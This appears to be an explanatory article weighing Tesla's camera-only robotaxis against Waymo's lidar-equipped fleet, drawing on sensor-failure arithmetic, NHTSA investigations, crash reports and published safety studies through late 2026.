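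Cheap sensors also let Tesla collect video from very many cars. Miller reports that by 2019 Tesla had more than a billion miles of driving from Autopilot-equipped cars, compared with about 10 million for Waymo. Tesla engineers could look for situations the software handled badly, find similar ones in the fleet's video, retrain the network and send the new version to the cars. In 2016, Niedermeyer himself had credited Tesla with a data advantage.

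Rare events reduce this advantage. Something that happens once in 100 million miles would appear about ten times in a billion miles, which gives a network very little to learn from. A fleet that had driven 10 million miles would probably never have encountered it. Weinberger expected diminishing returns from more data because some situations are unique. Lidar and radar offer some protection because they can detect a solid object in the way even if the software has never been trained to recognise it.

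Koopman, writing before Tesla launched its robotaxis, thinks lidar is probably not the most important part of the question. In his account, Tesla's choice of cheap sensors and a huge fleet pushed it towards end-to-end learning, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering and braking. People cannot label that much video from the fleet by hand, so the network learns by comparing its commands with what human drivers did. If the car stops at a red light where a pedestrian is crossing, engineers may not be able to tell whether it stopped for the light, the pedestrian or a manhole cover.

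Koopman says Waymo used separate networks for separate tasks and joined them with ordinary code, so engineers could test each network and correct particular mistakes. He expected Tesla's approach to need far more data, and more still because Tesla wanted to drive everywhere, but he admitted that outsiders could not tell whether its fleet was large enough. The contrast between the companies has weakened since he wrote. Miller reports that Waymo now trains its whole system together, though it keeps perception and planning separate.

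### When sensors disagree

Tesla also argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe. Karpathy said in 2021 that the camera-only system, trained on a vast collection of video, performed significantly better than the earlier system with radar. Tesla had used radar measurements to help label that video, so radar was still useful for training. In October 2021, Musk wrote that vision had become so good that radar was adding more noise than information.

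In August 2025 Musk extended the argument to lidar, calling the problem "sensor contention". He asked which sensor should win when lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras, and claimed that this problem was why Waymo's cars could not drive on motorways. Waymo began offering motorway trips to the public that November, so his example no longer holds, but the question of how to resolve conflicts between sensors remains.

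The benefit of adding lidar to cameras depends on how often both miss the same hazard. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose cameras miss one hazard in 10,000 and lidar misses one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both miss 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 of hazards, or one in 10 million. But the same conditions can impair both sensors. Heavy rain, for example, can obscure a camera lens and scatter laser pulses. If lidar misses a tenth of the hazards that cameras miss, both miss 1/10,000 × 1/10 of hazards, or one in 100,000. Adding lidar still makes the car ten times less likely to miss a hazard, but it misses 100 times as many as it would if the failures were independent.

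Suppose also that the cameras raise one false alarm every 10,000 miles and lidar raises two. The table uses the more pessimistic assumption, that the two sensors sometimes fail together.

| When the car brakes | Hazards missed per 10 million | False alarms per 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| When cameras report a hazard | 1,000 | 1 |
| When lidar reports a hazard | 10,000 | 2 |
| When either reports a hazard | 100 | Up to 3 |
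| Only when both report a hazard | 10,900 | At most 1 |

Musk's objection is partly right, because braking whenever either sensor signals a hazard produces more false alarms, and a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Requiring both sensors to signal a hazard before braking is worse, because the car then misses more hazards than it would with cameras alone. Tesla faced the same problem in 2016, when it planned to let radar trigger the brakes only once false alarms were rare.

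Software can give each sensor more or less weight depending on the conditions, relying on the cameras for the colour of a traffic light and on lidar for the distance to a wall, so engineers do not have to choose either rule. Carscoops reports that Waymo processes each sensor's data separately before combining it. According to Miller, the chip and driver-assistance supplier Mobileye goes further and has designed its robotaxi so that the cameras alone, or the lidar and radar alone, could drive the car safely.

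This takes extra work, and Dolgov acknowledges that more sensors bring more complexity. But Tesla also has to settle disagreements between its cameras, since their views overlap and glare may dazzle one but not another. Tesla's experience with the coarse radar in its older cars is also a weak guide to lidar, which gives a much more detailed picture.

Supporters of lidar can also overstate their case. Marc Pollefeys, a computer-vision professor at ETH Zurich, told IEEE Spectrum that three different sensors were extremely unlikely to make the same mistake at once. That holds when their failures have different causes, but fog and rain can impair both cameras and lidar. Radar is useful because it keeps working in those conditions.

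### Mark Rober's test

The best-known public comparison of the two approaches came from Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes science videos on YouTube. In March 2025 he drove a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot and a Lexus fitted with lidar towards a child-sized dummy. The Lexus stopped in every test. The Tesla stopped when the dummy stood in the road, when the dummy moved into its path and when bright lights shone at the car. It hit the dummy in artificial fog and in a heavy spray of water, and it drove through a wall painted to look like the road ahead.

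The test had serious flaws. Rober used Autopilot instead of the more advanced FSD software, and Luminar, a lidar manufacturer, supplied the other car. A handful of staged runs also cannot show how often either system would fail in traffic. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, later repeated the painted-wall test with FSD. A Model Y with Hardware 3 failed to stop, but a Cybertruck with Hardware 4 stopped, so at least one camera-only Tesla could detect the wall.

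Fog and heavy rain are far more common hazards than a painted wall. In either, a camera-only car can slow down as a careful driver would, and pull over if visibility gets too poor. To do that safely without a driver, it has to recognise when its cameras can no longer see far enough ahead for it to stop in time.

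## What cars on the road have shown

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA is investigating nine crashes in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust had impaired the cameras of customers' Teslas using FSD, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Electrek's coverage. One crash killed a pedestrian. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and has reached engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall.

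In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. In one, it asked for messages, test records and data related to an internal Tesla document whose title means roughly "radar saves us". Tesla had already handed over the document itself. The title suggests that someone at Tesla thought radar would help, but it doesn't show what tests the company ran or what the results were.

NHTSA is also examining Tesla's 2024 change to the alert that tells drivers FSD is working less well than usual. Tesla changed the alert from red to yellow and removed the sound. The alert matters because a supervised car can hand control to its driver when its cameras can't see, which is impossible when no one is in the driver's seat.

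These nine crashes are the most direct evidence from the road about the limits of cameras, but nine is a small number. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles its cars have driven on FSD in fog or glare, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate or compare it with that of human drivers, who can also be blinded by glare. In all nine crashes, a driver was supposed to be watching the road.

Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deaths in crashes where Tesla had reported that Autopilot or FSD was engaged, but redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about the crashes.

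Tesla replies that cars using FSD have far fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, says Tesla claims nine times fewer and disputes the method behind that figure. Even if Tesla's figure is right, it describes cameras and an attentive human working together, so only cars without a driver can show how well the cameras and software perform alone.

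### Austin with safety monitors

Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin on 22 June 2025. It used 10 to 12 Model Y cars, each with a safety monitor in the front seat, and most of the first riders were investors, analysts and influencers it had invited. Their videos soon showed some alarming driving. Carrier Management (2025) described one car that signalled a left turn, wobbled, then drove straight on into a lane meant for oncoming traffic and stayed there for about six seconds. Others braked suddenly for no visible reason or let passengers out in the middle of the road.

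Niedermeyer filmed one of the incidents from another vehicle. A robotaxi braked hard as it passed police cars that had their lights flashing but were not in its path. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported for Fortune, in *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla’s Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior*, that Niedermeyer's description of his YouTube video called it "downright unsafe" that the car had nearly stopped twice on public roads. Carscoops also described his footage. NHTSA contacted Tesla about the launch videos the day after the service opened, but did not open a formal investigation at that point.

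Niedermeyer was right that stopping like this is dangerous, since a following driver may not react in time. The video doesn't show why the car braked. Its software may have detected an obstacle that wasn't there or responded too cautiously to the police lights. Lidar could have confirmed that the lane was clear, but the software would still have had to determine how to respond to the lights.

In a more serious incident three weeks after the launch, a robotaxi tried to enter a railway crossing as a locomotive approached, and the safety monitor had to stop it. The passenger, a Tesla enthusiast, told his followers that the car "did not see that", according to Fortune (2025). He was guessing at the cause, but the monitor's intervention shows the car was not ready to drive him without a monitor.

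### Driverless rides

Tesla first ran robotaxis with no one in the front seats on 22 January 2026. The Drive reported that employees followed those early rides in separate cars, so Tesla was still monitoring the rides from outside. The driverless fleet then stayed small for months. In May, Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reported Tesla's first official count for Texas, which was 42 vehicles against Waymo's 577. Motor1's *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards* reported that only 14 Teslas operated unsupervised in June, down from 25.

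Tesla put the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi, into service in Austin on 3 September 2026. It has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger cannot take over. Tesla announced the same day that its robotaxis had covered more than a million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

NHTSA opened an audit of the Cybercab on launch day, but it concerns the vehicle's missing controls, not its cameras. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026) says the agency is examining how Tesla determined that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also builds a vehicle without a steering wheel, but equips it with lidar and radar as well as cameras. *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) contrasts the two companies' approaches to regulation: Tesla certified its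 own vehicle, while Zoox obtained a federal exemption.

Members of the public therefore ride in camera-only driverless taxis, so a car does not need lidar to carry a passenger across a city without a driver. Niedermeyer's podcast interview with Jame Gross, which opened with a California ruling on paid driverless rides in San Francisco, had a chapter titled "Teslas are not L4 AVs" (Level 4 autonomous vehicles). That was true of the cars Tesla had on the road then, but it is harder to defend now that some carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

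In 2016 Tesla promised a car that would drive itself in almost all circumstances, but its robotaxis still work only within boundaries the company has set. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* that one rider's 10-minute trip in September took 70 minutes because the Cybercab could not use highways.

Lambert pointed out in October that the Austin service also closes at 11 p.m., an hour earlier than it did when it launched in 2025 with monitors aboard. Musk's explanation about pets on dark roads is unusually good evidence of a weakness in the cameras because he has the most reason to deny one.

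The table compares the two companies' services. The vehicle counts come from Robotaxi Tracker, a site that combines public data with riders' sightings. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* and The Texas Tribune reported these counts. The mileages come from the companies themselves.

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras | Cameras, lidar and radar |
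| Vehicles | More than 1,300 (December 2026) | More than 4,000 (September 2026) |
| Cities | Six, in Texas and Florida (September 2026) | 14 (September 2026) |
| Hours | Until 11 p.m. in Austin | Around the clock in its main cities |
| Highways | Cybercab could not use them in September 2026 | Open to passengers in some cities since November 2025 |
| Autonomous miles | 10 million (December 2026) | More than 200 million (August 2026) |

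Tesla's vehicle count probably overstates how many cars are carrying passengers. The company had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas by 29 November, 285 of them in a single day, but riders had spotted only 518, according to Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026). The cars are also spread unevenly. Tesla had 34 cars in Houston when it enlarged its service area there in October, according to Lambert's *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (2026). The Austin service area grew by 56% in December to 689 square miles, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队里程破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026).

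The 10 million miles are hard to interpret because Tesla did not say whether they include trips with a monitor or testing before the service opened. Motorhead puts the driverless total at nearly 2 million by the end of September. To add another 8 million by 2 December, 1,000 cars would each have needed to average about 127 miles a day. A busy taxi can drive that far, but riders had seen only about half of the Cybercabs by then, so the total probably includes supervised miles.

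### Crash reports

Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA. By January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 in about eight months of robotaxi service, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Electrek estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles. *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reported this as nearly four times the human rate, even though the cars had monitors to prevent crashes.

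That comparison is weaker than it looks. *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026) says Electrek had to extrapolate the mileage from Tesla's earnings figures. Grzelewski describes the total as paid miles, and if it leaves out the miles the cars drove empty, the true crash rate was lower. Because there were only 14 crashes, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about one crash every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000. Robotaxi companies also report minor bumps that a human driver might never report.

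Until May 2026 Tesla withheld its descriptions of the crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders could not tell a serious software failure from a collision that another driver had caused. It then released all 17 descriptions for July 2025 to March 2026, as Electrek reported. They largely helped Tesla's case, since most of the crashes were undramatic. The average speed was 5.9 miles an hour, according to EVwire, and in several cases another vehicle had run into a stationary Tesla.

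Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported two crashes in which an employee was driving the robotaxi remotely, with no passengers aboard. One remote driver took over a car that would not move, then drove it over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. The other hit a construction barricade. Electrek (2026) reported a third such crash, in Houston, in July.

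Motorhead has since counted five Tesla crashes with a remote driver in control, and found none in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021. Remote driving matters because a Level 4 car should be able to reach a safe stop without human help. A remote employee may advise it on what to do next, but that is different from steering it. Tesla does not publish how often its employees steer its cars remotely, so "unsupervised" miles may include some that a human drove. The crashes provide little evidence about cameras, because a person caused them.

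Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes through September, 19 with monitors aboard and 24 without. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles, or about 83,000 per crash. They had nine crashes in the first 380,000 miles, or one every 42,000, and 15 in roughly 1.6 million miles in August and September, or about one every 107,000. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the driverless cars were improving as Tesla added more of them, contrary to Motorhead's argument that crashes were increasing faster than mileage.

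A simple count of crash reports can't establish whether Tesla is safer or more dangerous. The severity of the crashes and who caused them matter more. Dividing Waymo's 200 million miles by the 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox gives one report every 74,000 miles, slightly worse than Tesla's driverless figure, but that calculation mixes two companies, several years and some test driving.

Even the severity labels in crash reports need checking. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a September case in Dallas that Tesla reported as a minor injury with hospitalisation. The car had driven over a pothole at about 29 miles an hour, and one passenger later claimed to have sought medical care.

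The Cybercab's early crash record also looks worse in the headlines than in the details. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reported eight crashes in roughly its first two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* found that only four of them happened in driverless service, all at about 5 miles an hour or less. The two that caused injuries happened during higher-speed tests with a driver.

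### "Zero notable incidents"

In July 2026 Tesla claimed that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". Its filings for May to July include nine driverless crashes, by Motorhead's count, and Motor1 reported the claim alongside a passenger's video of an unattended Model Y pushing through a row of flexible bollards. Tesla could reasonably leave out a crash in which another driver hit a parked robotaxi. But Tesla decides what counts as notable and has not defined the term, so nobody can check whether it applied the same standard to every crash.

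Even if the claim is true, 380,000 miles without a notable incident does not rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate as high as one every 127,000 miles. At that rate, a driver who covers 12,000 miles a year would have one about every ten and a half years. This limit assumes that notable incidents happen at random, at an average rate of *r* per mile. The chance of having none in *n* miles is then *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so the highest rate compatible with a clean record is about 3/*n*.

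Deaths are rare, so comparing death rates takes far more driving. A company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show, with the same confidence, that its cars beat the human rate of roughly one death per 100 million miles. Tesla is far short of that. Waymo had not reached it by August, although it had driven enough to measure less severe crashes well.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo has much stronger evidence than Tesla that its cars are safer than human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human at the wheel. They compared the cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured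 a pedestrian.

The researchers worked for Waymo, which had an interest in the result, but they published their method in a peer-reviewed journal. A comparison of insurance claims also found that Waymo's cars did better than human drivers. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with claims against human drivers, and found 92% fewer for bodily injury. Claims are a useful check because they depend on what injured people and insurers do, not on how Waymo classifies a crash.

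Outsiders cannot repeat this analysis for Tesla, because its crash reports do not come with the mileage for each city and type of road. NHTSA also cautions that companies have sometimes misclassified which kind of automation was engaged. Tesla has not yet shown that it is as safe as Waymo, though it may turn out to be.

### What the comparison can say about lidar

Waymo's better evidence cannot be credited to lidar alone, because other differences between Waymo and Tesla could also prevent crashes. Waymo's cars use detailed maps and different software, and the company had been developing driverless cars for more than a decade before Tesla opened its Austin service. It chooses its own streets and has its own procedures for helping a car that gets stuck.

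Some mistakes have little to do with measuring distance. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses, which lidar can detect. Tesla faces a petition alleging that its robotaxis speed in active school zones. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petitioner supplied three videos, and the agency has yet to decide whether to investigate. If the allegation is true, the cars either misread the signs or failed to obey them, and lidar would not help with either problem.

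Tesla's growth is also evidence against a strong version of Waymo's argument. Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that Waymo calls the attempt to turn driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Tesla has now developed driverless taxis this way, though it still has to show that they can match Waymo's safety over far more miles, at night and on highways.

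A fairer test of lidar would use the same car and software developer on the same routes, with one version trained on cameras alone and the other on cameras and lidar. Waymo could run part of this test on recordings of its past drives, by checking which hazards a well-trained camera-only system detected too late. The results would be most informative in darkness, glare and fog, where the choice of sensors should matter most.
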